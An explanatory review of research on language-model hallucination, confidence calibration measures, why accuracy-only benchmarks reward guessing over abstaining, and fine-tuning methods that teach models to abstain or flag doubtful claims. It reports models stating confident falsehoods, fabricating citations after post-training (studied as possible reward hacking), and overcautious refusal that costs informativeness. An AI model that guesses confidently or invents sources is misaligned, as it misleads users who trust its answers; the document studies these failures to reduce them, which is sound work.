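# Uncertainty-aware fine-tuning and external tools for checking the credibility of language model outputs

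## Confidence, calibration and why trained models guess

A language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Its output is as fluent when false as when true, and researchers call a plausible, confidently stated falsehood a hallucination. In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three popular chatbots what PGGB stands for (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named a closed-end investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none of the chatbots replied "I don't know".

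There are two main ways to judge how credible such an answer is. The first is uncertainty-aware fine-tuning, in which developers train the model further to report how likely its answer is to be right, or to abstain (decline to answer) when that likelihood is low. The second is to check the answer with a tool outside the model. Evidence tools, such as search engines, return information that a person or a model then has to judge. For example, a search for PGGB might return the Production Guild of Great Britain, and the reader would still have to decide whether that is the PGGB in question. Execution tools, such as code interpreters and proof assistants (programs that check every step of a formal proof), compute or prove results by fixed rules. They can determine whether 8,191 is a prime number, but not what an abbreviation means.

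### How a model learns to answer

Models read and write text in tokens, which are chunks of a few characters each. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the same work, gives the example of the word DEEPSEEK, which a model may receive as D, EEP, SEE and K. This partly explains why, in ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds the word contains.

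Training has two stages. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's internal numbers until it gives high probability to the tokens that come next in a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues any text in a likely way. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions with good answers. It also includes reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring procedure rewards some of them, and training makes outputs like the rewarded ones more probable. The choice of what to reward therefore shapes how the model behaves when it lacks the answer.

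### What makes a confidence figure good

Confidence is a number from 0 to 1 that estimates how likely an answer is to be right. The model may write it out, as in "70%" (verbalized confidence), or someone may compute it from the model, for instance by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, distinguish two properties of confidence. Calibration means that confidence matches how often answers are right, so that 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. Discrimination, which they call ranking performance, is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its absolute level.

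Ten answers with invented confidences are enough to compute the usual measures of both.

| Answer | Stated confidence | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | right | 0.01 |
| 2 | 90% | right | 0.01 |
| 3 | 90% | right | 0.01 |
| 4 | 90% | right | 0.01 |
| 5 | 90% | wrong | 0.81 |
| 6 | 60% | right | 0.16 |
| 7 | 60% | right | 0.16 |
| 8 | 60% | wrong | 0.36 |
| 9 | 60% | wrong | 0.36 |
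| 10 | 20% | wrong | 0.04 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives five answers at 90% confidence, four at 60% and one at 20%. If four of the five answers at 90% are right, accuracy in that group is 80% and the gap is 0.10. If two of the four at 60% are right, the gap is also 0.10. If the single answer at 20% is wrong, the gap is 0.20. The ECE is then 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.11. Confidence varies more widely in real models, so evaluators group answers into ranges such as 80–90%, and the result depends somewhat on the ranges they choose.

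The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A lower score is better. The last column adds up to 1.93, so the score here is 0.193. More than two fifths of the 1.93 comes from answer 5, the one confident mistake.

AUROC measures discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 such pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 14, the two tie in 8, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 2. AUROC is therefore (14 + 4)/24 = 0.75. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

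Suppose a second model gives the same ten answers and attaches 60% confidence to every one. Six of the ten are right, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to separate the right answers from the wrong ones. A third model attaches 99% to each right answer and 98% to each wrong one. Its confidence separates them perfectly, but a reader who trusted the figures would think the four wrong answers were almost certainly right.

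| Model | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidences from the table | 0.11 | 0.193 | 0.75 |
| Always 60% | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| 99% if right, 98% if wrong | 0.40 | 0.384 | 1.00 |

ECE alone would rank the second model first, and AUROC alone would rank the third first. The Brier score penalizes both poor calibration and poor discrimination. It is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that reporting the true probability gives the best expected score, which matters for training. If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model reports q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term does not depend on q, and the second is smallest when q = p.

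None of these figures measures how often a model produces falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that is always wrong has no calibration error if it attaches 0% confidence to every answer. Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUASn*, object more generally to reporting accuracy and confidence measures side by side. They argue that users rely on a confidence figure to accept or reject an answer, so an evaluation should score that decision, with penalties for wrong answers and for rejections. They also criticise measures that assess only ranking, because these do not capture over- or underconfidence.

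### Why pretraining leaves errors behind

Some hallucinations come from wrong statements in the training text. The main theorem of Kalai and colleagues concerns those that would remain even if the training text contained no errors. It links producing text to the easier task of classifying a given text as valid or not.

Take a finite set of plausible texts and split it into valid ones, V, and errors, E. Set up a test in which half the texts come from the training distribution, all of them valid, and half are errors drawn at random. Any language model can sit this test, because it assigns a probability to every text. Label a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise label it an error. Let M be the share of the test that the model mislabels in this way, and G the share of its own output that is erroneous. Then

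G ≥ 2M − |V|/|E| − δ.

The error rate in generated text is at least about twice the error rate in classification, minus two corrections. The first, |V|/|E|, is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones. For a person's birthday, for example, one date is correct and 364 are incorrect. The second, δ, is the difference between the total probability of texts above the threshold under the model and under the training distribution.

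The factor of two comes from the make-up of the test. Each error text is 1/(2|E|) of the test. The model mislabels an error as valid only if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, so the text's share of the model's output is more than twice its share of the test. The model can also mislabel valid texts, by giving them probabilities at or below the threshold. These texts make up twice as large a share of the training distribution as of the test. When δ is small, about that same share of the model's output is below the threshold. Valid texts account for very little of this output, at most |V|/|E|, because each has a probability of 1/|E| or less. The rest consists of errors.

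The theorem must hold even for models that never err. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes from a lecture by Kalai, tests the bound on two such models. A perfect copy of the training distribution makes no errors and is also nearly perfect at classification. A model that outputs only "I don't know" makes no errors either, but it classifies badly, and the inequality still holds because δ is close to 1. Pretraining pushes models away from that second case. If δ were not zero, scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down would improve the model's predictions of the training text, and pretraining optimizes for such improvements. This kind of calibration applies only at a single threshold and to the probabilities of whole texts. It does not mean that answers a chatbot gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, and reinforcement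 learning that rewards only correct answers tends to damage calibration further.

Classification is hard, and M is therefore large, when facts follow no pattern. A model can learn the rules of spelling, but a stranger's birthday does not follow from anything else, so the model has to guess it unless it was in the training data. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a second bound, which states that a pretrained model's hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays. With N training examples, the exact bound for birthdays subtracts 2/364, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N and δ from this share, and holds with probability of at least 99%. For a billion examples, the first two corrections are about half a percentage point each, which lowers the bound from 20%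 to about 19% minus δ.

The facts a model saw in training bear on its errors because they help estimate how common unseen facts are. Under a result that goes back to Alan Turing, the share of a sample made up of items that occur only once estimates the probability that the next item will be new. The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* relies on the fact that a birthday missing from the training data cannot affect training. The date can therefore be treated as if it were drawn at random after training, so no classifier can do better than a coin toss on it. The supplement also includes a calibrated model whose error rate is close to the bound, which means the bound cannot be made much stronger.

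The bound assumes that facts are random and independent of one another, and it explains some well-known hallucinations poorly. Models have often invented references, even though published books and articles usually appear many times in training text, on home pages, in CVs and in other people's reference lists. Kalai and colleagues attribute this instead to neural networks storing titles less reliably than a database would. The bound also does not apply to every finished system. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues describe hallucination as inevitable only for base models, since a system that combined a database of questions and answers with a calculator, and answered "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk by co-author Vempala (2025), adds that post-training could in principle reduce the rate to zero.

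### Why scoring rewards the guess

The second half of the argument is about why post-training has not done so. Developers use scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) to choose between models, methods and training data, and most benchmarks measure only the share of right answers. Under that rule, "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer, so any guess with some chance of being right does better on average. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's plain-language summary, uses the birthday example again: a random date is right one time in 365, while an abstention never scores. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for an abstention. The tenth, WildBench, gave a little credit, but its guidelines might still place an abstention below an answer with factual errors.

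Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and gave no answer to the remaining 63.2%. Ranking the models by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead, although it gave more than three times as many false answers.

A penalty for errors changes the best strategy. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and an error cost L points. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect p − L(1 − p) from answering, and this is positive exactly when

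p > L/(1 + L).

The confidence threshold for answering is 50% with L = 1, 75% with L = 3, and 90% with L = 9. At L = 3, a random guess at a birthday has an expected score of about −2.99 points. Ordinary accuracy scoring has no penalty for errors, so the threshold is zero and guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining. Scoring errors as zero and awarding L/(1 + L) points for abstaining, or 0.75 points for L = 3, gives the same threshold as penalizing errors.

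The principle is old, since Estienne and colleagues trace the option to reject an input, with a penalty for doing so, to a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow on character recognition, and several national examinations have used negative marking. Kalai and colleagues propose two changes in how to apply the principle. The first is to state the scoring in the question, which they call an open rubric. Models can't adjust to a hidden penalty, so a cautious model does better when the penalty is high and a bold one when it is low. If the question states the penalty, one model can be best at every level. The second change is to put such scoring into the benchmarks that developers already report, since a separate hallucination test has little influence beside many accuracy scores.

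### The SimpleQA experiment

Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard on four leading models of the time to see which kind of scoring would encourage developers to adopt one. The model answers the question twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, the system returns the first answer. If not, it abstains. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores by subtraction, so they may be off by a point.

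| Model | Right, without → with check | Wrong, without → with check | Score at L = 1 with scoring stated, without → with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors for three of the models and a third for Claude Opus 4.5. Every model also lost some right answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check. When the questions stated the scoring, all four models scored higher with the check than without it at every penalty tested, including zero.

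The gain of one or two percentage points at L = 0 came from a different step. The instructions there told the model never to abstain, so instead of running the check, the model picked the better of its two answers. At L = 1, the check also improved scores when the questions did not mention the penalty, so the penalty alone is enough to make caution worthwhile. Stating the penalty did help the models without the check, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

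At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models without the check scored below zero, worse than a program that always abstains. For L = 3, this means fewer than 75% of the answers they chose to give were right, although they had been instructed to abstain below that level of confidence. They mostly abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough.

### Objections to the account

Kalai and colleagues argue that models will still be rewarded for guessing even as they gain access to search and their accuracy approaches 100%. Some questions have no findable answer, such as an unlisted birthday, and accuracy scoring still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing. Search also does little to correct a miscount of letters. The argument establishes that the incentive remains, but not how much harm it does once few unanswerable questions are left.

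Recent scores suggest that the harm has shrunk but not disappeared. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics that penalizes wrong answers but not abstentions, on a scale from −100 to 100. At its launch in late 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best reached 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. As of December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a score of 67, on a revised set without the questions that had become too easy. It answers 79% of the questions correctly. If the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as the scale implies, it answers about 12% wrongly, which is more than half of the questions it doesn't get right. For Gemini 4 Carbon, that share is only 4%. For LFM3-1.7B, a very small model,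 it is 8%, which fits OpenAI's remark that a model with little knowledge can still recognize its limits.

It is harder to show that rewards cause the guessing. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, observes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes without separating the two by experiment. He put 900 questions on law, science and medicine to twelve checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at successive stages of training. Fabricated citations rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after post-training. Asking for citations raised fabrication sharply in the post-trained versions but not in the base models. He had also predicted that the rise would be concentrated where fabrication was most tempting, but it was not, and instruction-following could explain the rest. His verdict on whether reward is the cause is "possibly,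 but not proven", and proving it would require changing the reward during training.

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive account. They argue that the transformer, the network design behind current language models, only continues patterns of words, with no internal signal for missing knowledge and no way to withhold an answer. They conclude that only an external validator can stop hallucination. They report that their own validator, which checks claims against a structured store of facts, prevented all false answers in their tests. This is good evidence for checking claims where such a store exists. Their stronger claim, that changes in training cannot make a model abstain when it should, is hard to reconcile with GPT-5-mini, which declined most SimpleQA questions and made about a quarter as many errors as o4-mini. Their position is also closer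 to that of Kalai and colleagues than the title suggests, since the pretraining bound of Kalai and colleagues does not depend on incentives.

The more damaging criticism is that the remedy, a stated threshold, helps only if the model compares that threshold with a sound estimate of its own chance of being right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which trains and tests models with a rescaled version of the same scoring, points out that the rule supplies an incentive but does not ensure that the model knows its true probability of success. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models kept answering almost every question as the stated penalty rose, even when the best policy was to abstain on most of them.

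Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested the proposal on twelve checkpoints of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). At a threshold of 75%, adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or the words "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have increased it. The models responded to the mention of abstaining and hardly at all to the threshold. The threshold still had little effect when Moon told the models the probability that their answer was correct, so that they only had to compare two numbers. Larger models may do better, as the four in the SimpleQA experiment did, but a rise in abstention doesn't prove that a model is following the rule.

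Moon also tried applying the threshold outside the model. He asked each model whether its answer was correct, took the probability it gave to "yes", and corrected that probability using questions with known answers. A fixed rule then decided whether to answer. Coverage necessarily shrank as the threshold rose, and at a threshold of 50% the rule did better than the models' own decisions under the "I abstain" line. But when he made the correction on one set of trivia questions and used it on another, the rule did worse than those decisions at a threshold of 75%.

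## Fine-tuning on examples of right and wrong answers

A rule for when a model should abstain depends on reliable confidence estimates, and the most direct way to improve them is to train the model on its own correct and incorrect answers. Developers collect questions with known answers, have the model respond, grade the responses, and then train it further on the grades.

### From grades to probabilities

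Suppose a developer asks a model for the capital of Australia and it answers "Sydney". The training example is the question, the model's answer and the grade "wrong". If another model answers "Canberra", its example for the same question is graded "right". After a few thousand questions, the developer has a record of where the first model succeeds and fails.

The grades contain no probabilities, but a model can learn probabilities from them. Training works by reducing a quantity called the loss. Let q be the probability of "right" that the model reports. The usual loss is −ln q if the answer is right and −ln(1 − q) if it is wrong. Now take a group of questions that the model cannot tell apart, and suppose a share p of its answers to them is right. Its average loss on the group is

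−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q),

which is lowest at q = p. With p = 0.7, reporting 70% costs 0.61 on average and reporting 99% costs 1.39. This makes the loss a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score, on which some developers build rewards for reinforcement learning. The result assumes enough examples, sound grades, and later questions that resemble the ones in training.

Multiple-choice answers are easy to grade reliably, but free-text answers are harder because "NYC" and "New York City" should both count as right. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) compared automatic graders with human ones on five exam subjects. A program that only searched each response for the reference answer misjudged the model's accuracy by an average of 16.8 percentage points. GPT-3.5 Turbo was off by 8.7 points and GPT-4 by 4.5. Kapoor and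 colleagues chose GPT-3.5 Turbo for its speed and cost. A model trained on these grades learns the grader's standard, so a lenient grader produces an overconfident model.

The approach goes back to two papers from 2022. Lin, Hilton and Evans, in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, fine-tuned a model to write its confidence after its answer, as in "Confidence: 90%". They also had the model label an answer true or false and used the probability of "True" as the confidence. Kadavath and colleagues, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained a classification head, a small added component that outputs a probability instead of text. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024) points out that neither group taught the model to decline a question.

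### A separate judgement of each answer

Kapoor and colleagues left the answering model unchanged and trained a second version of it as a judge. The judge takes a question and a proposed answer and estimates the probability that the answer is right. They trained judges from six open models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, using about 20,000 questions from 16 public datasets. They tested the judges on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, both in its usual form and with the options removed so that the models had to write their own answers.

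The judge that needed the least compute was a probe, a small network that takes the model's internal features as input while the model stays fixed. It beat untrained methods on multiple-choice questions but not reliably on free text. For free text, Kapoor and colleagues also had to change the features. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Describing the task to the model in words, with "i" for no and "ii" for yes, improved results further.

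Two additions improved the judge's calibration. The first, a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions, cut the average ECE from 0.299 to 0.108 and barely changed AUROC, which went from 0.702 to 0.716. The second, temperature scaling, divides the judge's raw scores by a single number before they become probabilities. Kapoor and colleagues fitted that number on 2,000 questions held out from training. Temperature scaling makes the judge's confidence more or less extreme without changing which of two answers has the higher confidence.

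Methods without this training did worse on free text. The models' stated confidence separated right from wrong answers about as well as the weaker trained judges did, but it was poorly calibrated even after temperature scaling. Sampling ten answers and measuring how many agreed gave good calibration but separated right from wrong answers poorly. Even the most capable untuned model had a lower AUROC than the weakest tuned one. These were open models from 2023 and 2024, so the comparison does not show how well current models do without tuning.

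A developer doesn't need many graded answers. Kapoor and colleagues varied the number from 200 to 20,000 and found that about 1,000 were enough to beat the simpler methods and were almost as useful as the full set. Adding more still helped, but the gains slowed after about 5,000. Needing so few matters most in specialist fields, where an expert has to do the grading.

#### How far the judgement carries over

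The training questions included almost nothing from the social sciences, yet the judges did about as well there as in other subjects. Judges trained on free-text answers also worked on multiple-choice ones. Going from multiple-choice to free-text answers was harder, though the best version still worked. On questions with no known answer, the tuned judges gave lower confidence than the untuned models did.

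Programming was a harder test because the training data contained no code. The models wrote solutions to 62 easy problems, and a solution counted as right if it passed every test case.

| Model | Problems solved | AUROC, untuned → tuned judge | ECE, untuned → tuned judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 2 | 0.569 → 0.800 | 0.410 → 0.464 |
| Mistral 7B | 17 | 0.662 → 0.851 | 0.702 → 0.214 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 13 | 0.471 → 0.702 | 0.527 → 0.561 |

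Discrimination improved for all three models, although the LLaMA-2 figure depends on two correct solutions. Calibration improved for only one model. A developer who moves such a judge to a new kind of task may get a useful ranking of answers, but would need new graded examples before trusting the percentages.

Kapoor and colleagues also tested whether the judges had only learned which topics tend to produce mistakes, without assessing the answers. They kept the grades but replaced the model's answers in the training data with incorrect ones, so that only the questions could predict the grades. The resulting judge performed as well as the probe but clearly worse than one trained on the real answers. Topic difficulty therefore explains part of the judges' skill, and the rest comes from comparing the answer with the question.

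A trained model's ability to judge answers seems to depend little on self-knowledge. Mistral 7B was better at judging LLaMA-2 7B's answers than LLaMA-2 7B was, whereas Kadavath and colleagues had concluded that models are best at evaluating their own output. In practice, a developer can train an open model to judge a closed model's answers.

#### Whether people use the figures

In a preliminary user study, Kapoor and colleagues tested how people use such confidence figures. They recruited 181 people in the United States, who each answered 60 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In most versions of the study, participants saw an answer from Mistral 7B Instruct and a confidence figure. When the figure came from a trained judge, participants followed the model more at high confidence and less at low confidence. They mostly ignored randomly generated figures.

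The effect on results was smaller. Confidence figures helped the weakest participants most and did little for average accuracy. Only about 20 people took part in each version, and they saw after every question whether the answer was right, so they could quickly learn how far to trust the model. Chatbot users rarely get that feedback, so they might rely on the figures more than the participants did and would be slower to notice bad ones.

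### Training a model to abstain or to flag its claims

A reader given a judge's percentage still has to decide what to do with a doubtful answer. The alternative is to train the model to express the doubt in its own response.

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) argued that ordinary instruction tuning, which trains a model on requests paired with good responses, encourages hallucination. Some of those responses contain facts that the model never learned in pretraining, and training on them teaches it to answer whether or not it has the knowledge. The researchers first ask the model every training question. They add "I am sure" to the reference answer if the model was right and "I am unsure" if it was wrong, then fine-tune the model on the result. After this training, the model answers a question, is then asked whether it is sure, and completes a sentence that begins "I am".

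*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) uses the method because of its "broad adoption". Its version replaces the answer with "I don't know" when the question is beyond the model's knowledge.

Zhang and colleagues scored R-Tuning by average precision, which rises both when a model gets more answers right and when it ranks right answers above wrong ones. On MMLU subjects like those in training, LLaMA-13B scored 68.9 with R-Tuning and 51.9 with ordinary fine-tuning. On new topics in ParaRel, a set of factual questions, it scored 77.3 with R-Tuning and 64.1 with ordinary fine-tuning. The smaller LLaMA-7B scored lower on those topics with R-Tuning (74.6) than with ordinary fine-tuning (78.1).

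R-Tuning's most striking results come from three sets of questions with false premises or invented concepts. The R-Tuning models refused 87% to 99% of these questions, while models with ordinary fine-tuning refused 1% to 35%. But every question in these sets should be refused, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%. The test does not measure how many good answers a user would lose to unnecessary refusals.

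#### Disagreement as a substitute for grades

Zhang and colleagues also tried to produce the "sure" and "unsure" labels without grading. They asked each question ten times and computed the entropy of the answers,

u = −Σ p ln p,

where p is the share of the ten that gave a particular answer. Ten identical answers have an entropy of 0, an even split between two answers has 0.69, and ten different answers have 2.30. The half of the questions with the highest entropy received the label "unsure". This version had a higher average precision than the graded one in eight of twelve comparisons. The training text still contained the reference answers, so the saving was in the labels and not in the whole dataset.

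The calculation treats differently worded answers as different, which is a problem for free text. Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping answers that mean the same and then applying the formula to the groups. As a training target, it would let developers label longer answers without a reference answer for each. It takes more computation, because another model has to compare the sampled answers in pairs. A fine-tuned model can avoid this extra computation in use, since it has learned to predict the disagreement from a single pass. In the experiments with plain entropy, the tuned model did better than a conventionally tuned one that answered each question ten times at test time. On familiar ParaRel topics, LLaMA-13B scored 95.4 against 89.4, though part of the difference came from more accurate answers.

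Entropy measures consistency, and a model can be consistently wrong. If it answers "Sydney" all ten times, the entropy is 0 and the question gets the label "sure". The cut is also fixed at half, so a model that knows almost everything gets as many "unsure" labels as one that knows very little.

#### The cost in informativeness

A short factual question has one answer to accept or refuse, but a paragraph may contain twenty claims, three of them doubtful. *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) deals with individual claims. It gives an example from LIMA, a dataset of carefully written responses, one of which cites "(Klämbt, 2009)" for a fact about brain cells. Few models will have learned such an obscure reference, so training on it may teach them to invent citations.

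Wu and colleagues measured how familiar a model was with each claim in the training responses. For every token in a claim, they took the model's likely alternatives and used a second model to identify which kept the meaning and which contradicted it. If alternatives that keep the meaning have a total probability of 0.6 and those that contradict it 0.2, the token scores 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The claim's uncertainty is one minus the product of its tokens' scores, so a claim with two such tokens has an uncertainty of 1 − 0.75² = 0.44. They classified the most uncertain quarter of all claims as unfamiliar.

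One of their methods, UNIT-cut, removes the unfamiliar claims and has a language model rewrite what remains. The table compares it with ordinary fine-tuning on LFRQA, a set of long, human-written answers to questions in seven fields. The test prompts asked for biographies and for descriptions of things that have no Wikipedia page. GPT-4o scored how informative the responses were, regardless of whether their claims were true. A score of 50 means they were as informative as those of a model tuned on LIMA.

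| Model and test | True claims, ordinary → UNIT-cut | Informativeness, ordinary → UNIT-cut |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, biographies | 50% → 71% | 15.6 → 10.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no Wikipedia page | 74% → 89% | 18.8 → 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, biographies | 50% → 54% | 47.5 → 39.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, no Wikipedia page | 81% → 83% | 39.9 → 45.2 |

Wu and colleagues found that truthfulness rose in all 32 of their comparisons across models, tests and mixtures of training data. Informativeness always fell for the smaller model, while results for the larger one were mixed. Part of the gain in truthfulness therefore comes from attempting less, which a count of true claims alone would not show.

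Their other method, UNIT-ref, keeps the full response and adds a list of the claims the model is unsure about. This preserved both truthfulness and informativeness, but the lists were of little help in finding errors. Wu and colleagues measured this with balanced accuracy, the average of the share of false claims flagged and the share of true claims left unflagged. The models scored between 49% and 55%, where chance is 50%. They were better at reproducing the uncertainty measure they had been trained on, scoring 57% to 72%. The weakness was therefore largely in the measure, which separated false from true claims with a balanced accuracy of at most 66%, even with its exact values and the best possible cut-off.

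The measure also works better for independent facts than for reasoning. Suppose a model calculates a = 3 when the correct value is 4, then adds one to get b = 4. The second step can look certain because it follows correctly from the first mistake.

### A loss on individual tokens

Instead of training a model to write about its uncertainty, a developer can change the loss so that the token probabilities themselves become more informative. Krishnan, Khanna and Tickoo (2024), in *Enhancing Trust in Large Language Models via Uncertainty-Calibrated Fine-Tuning*, proposed such a loss under the name uncertainty-aware causal language modeling, or UA-CLM. At each position in the training text, it compares the token that the model considers most likely with the one that actually comes next. Let R be the positions where they match and W the positions where they do not. P is the probability of the most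 likely token, and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over all possible tokens. The loss is

−(1/|W|) Σ P ln(tanh H) − (1/|R|) Σ (1 − P) ln(1 − tanh H),

where the first sum runs over W and the second over R. The function tanh squeezes the entropy into the range from 0 to 1: tanh 0.4 is 0.38 and tanh 2 is 0.96. Four cases show what the formula penalizes.

| Most likely token | P | H | Calculation | Cost |
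|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, confident | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 × 0.968 | 0.87 |
| Wrong, hesitant | 0.3 | 2 | 0.3 × 0.037 | 0.01 |
| Correct, confident | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 × 0.478 | 0.05 |
| Correct, hesitant | 0.3 | 2 | 0.7 × 3.325 | 2.33 |

Training therefore spreads out the model's probabilities where it tends to be wrong and concentrates them where it tends to be right.

A token counts as "correct" here if it matches the reference text. If the reference begins "Paris is the capital of France" and the model would begin "France's capital is Paris", its first token counts as an error even though the sentence is true. With this loss, the model therefore learns uncertainty about wording as well as about facts. This does little harm when answers are one or two words long, but more when they are long.

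Krishnan and colleagues claim a theoretical guarantee that the loss reaches exactly zero in the ideal case, where every wrong token has probability 0. That case cannot occur, because a wrong token here is by definition the model's most likely token, which always has a probability above 0. The flaw matters little in practice, since high entropy alone brings the loss close to zero. With P = 0.3 and H = 3, the loss for a wrong token is only 0.0015.

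More seriously, the formula does not tie probability to frequency. It averages the wrong and the correct positions separately, so the share of wrong tokens does not affect the loss. A model that had the same P and H at every position would have the same loss whether 5% or 50% of its tokens were wrong. A low loss requires the model to separate right tokens from wrong ones, which is discrimination. Calibration may also improve, but only experiments can establish that.

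#### Results of the token-level loss

Krishnan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 models on CoQA, which has questions about a supplied passage, and TriviaQA, which tests general knowledge. They used 20% of each dataset for training and the rest for testing. They then sampled five answers per question and used semantic entropy to predict which answers were wrong. The table gives the AUROC for these predictions and includes a comparison with unlikelihood training, an older loss that lowers the probability of unwanted tokens.

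| Model and questions | Before tuning | Ordinary tuning | Unlikelihood | UA-CLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, CoQA | 0.747 | 0.689 | 0.650 | 0.774 |
| Llama-2-13B, CoQA | 0.711 | 0.691 | 0.716 | 0.769 |
| Llama-2-7B, TriviaQA | 0.832 | 0.837 | 0.828 | 0.842 |
| Llama-2-13B, TriviaQA | 0.837 | 0.841 | 0.846 | 0.845 |

On CoQA, ordinary tuning worsened discrimination and UA-CLM improved it. On TriviaQA, all the methods performed similarly, with unlikelihood training slightly ahead for the larger model. Calibration followed a similar pattern. For Llama-2-7B on CoQA, ECE was 0.034 after ordinary tuning and 0.009 after UA-CLM, with no loss of accuracy. On TriviaQA, UA-CLM only lowered ECE from 0.241 to 0.209, which leaves an average gap of about 21 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. UA-CLM was thus more effective when the model could find the answer in a passage than when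 it had to recall a fact, which is when hallucination is the greater danger.

Krishnan and colleagues also compared UA-CLM with an earlier version of Kapoor and colleagues' method, and UA-CLM did better in most comparisons. However, they scored both methods by the entropy and probability of the answers rather than by the judgement of correctness that Kapoor and colleagues train a model to give. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about which method gives better confidence estimates.

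Some of the benefit carried over to new tasks. Krishnan and colleagues had the 7B model write biographies after training on CoQA, and counted disagreements with GPT-4's biographies as errors, although GPT-4 can itself be wrong. The AUROC of predictive entropy, which does not group answers by meaning, was 0.737 with UA-CLM and 0.512 with ordinary tuning. With semantic entropy, the two were almost equal, at 0.535 and 0.528. The model also became better at telling biomedical questions from CoQA questions, with an AUROC of 0.906 instead of 0.790. This is useful for detecting unfamiliar kinds of questions, but it does not test whether the model can recognize false answers.

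### Keeping calibration through later training

Most chatbots go through preference training, which makes responses that people prefer more probable. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, link the resulting overconfidence to preference collapse, in which a model favours preferred responses too heavily. They propose further fine-tuning on knowledge from the field where the model will be used. Up to a point, which they define by bounds on ECE, this can restore calibration without making the model less capable. When developers push performance beyond that point, fine-tuning alone no longer ensures good calibration, so they add a penalty on calibration error to the loss.

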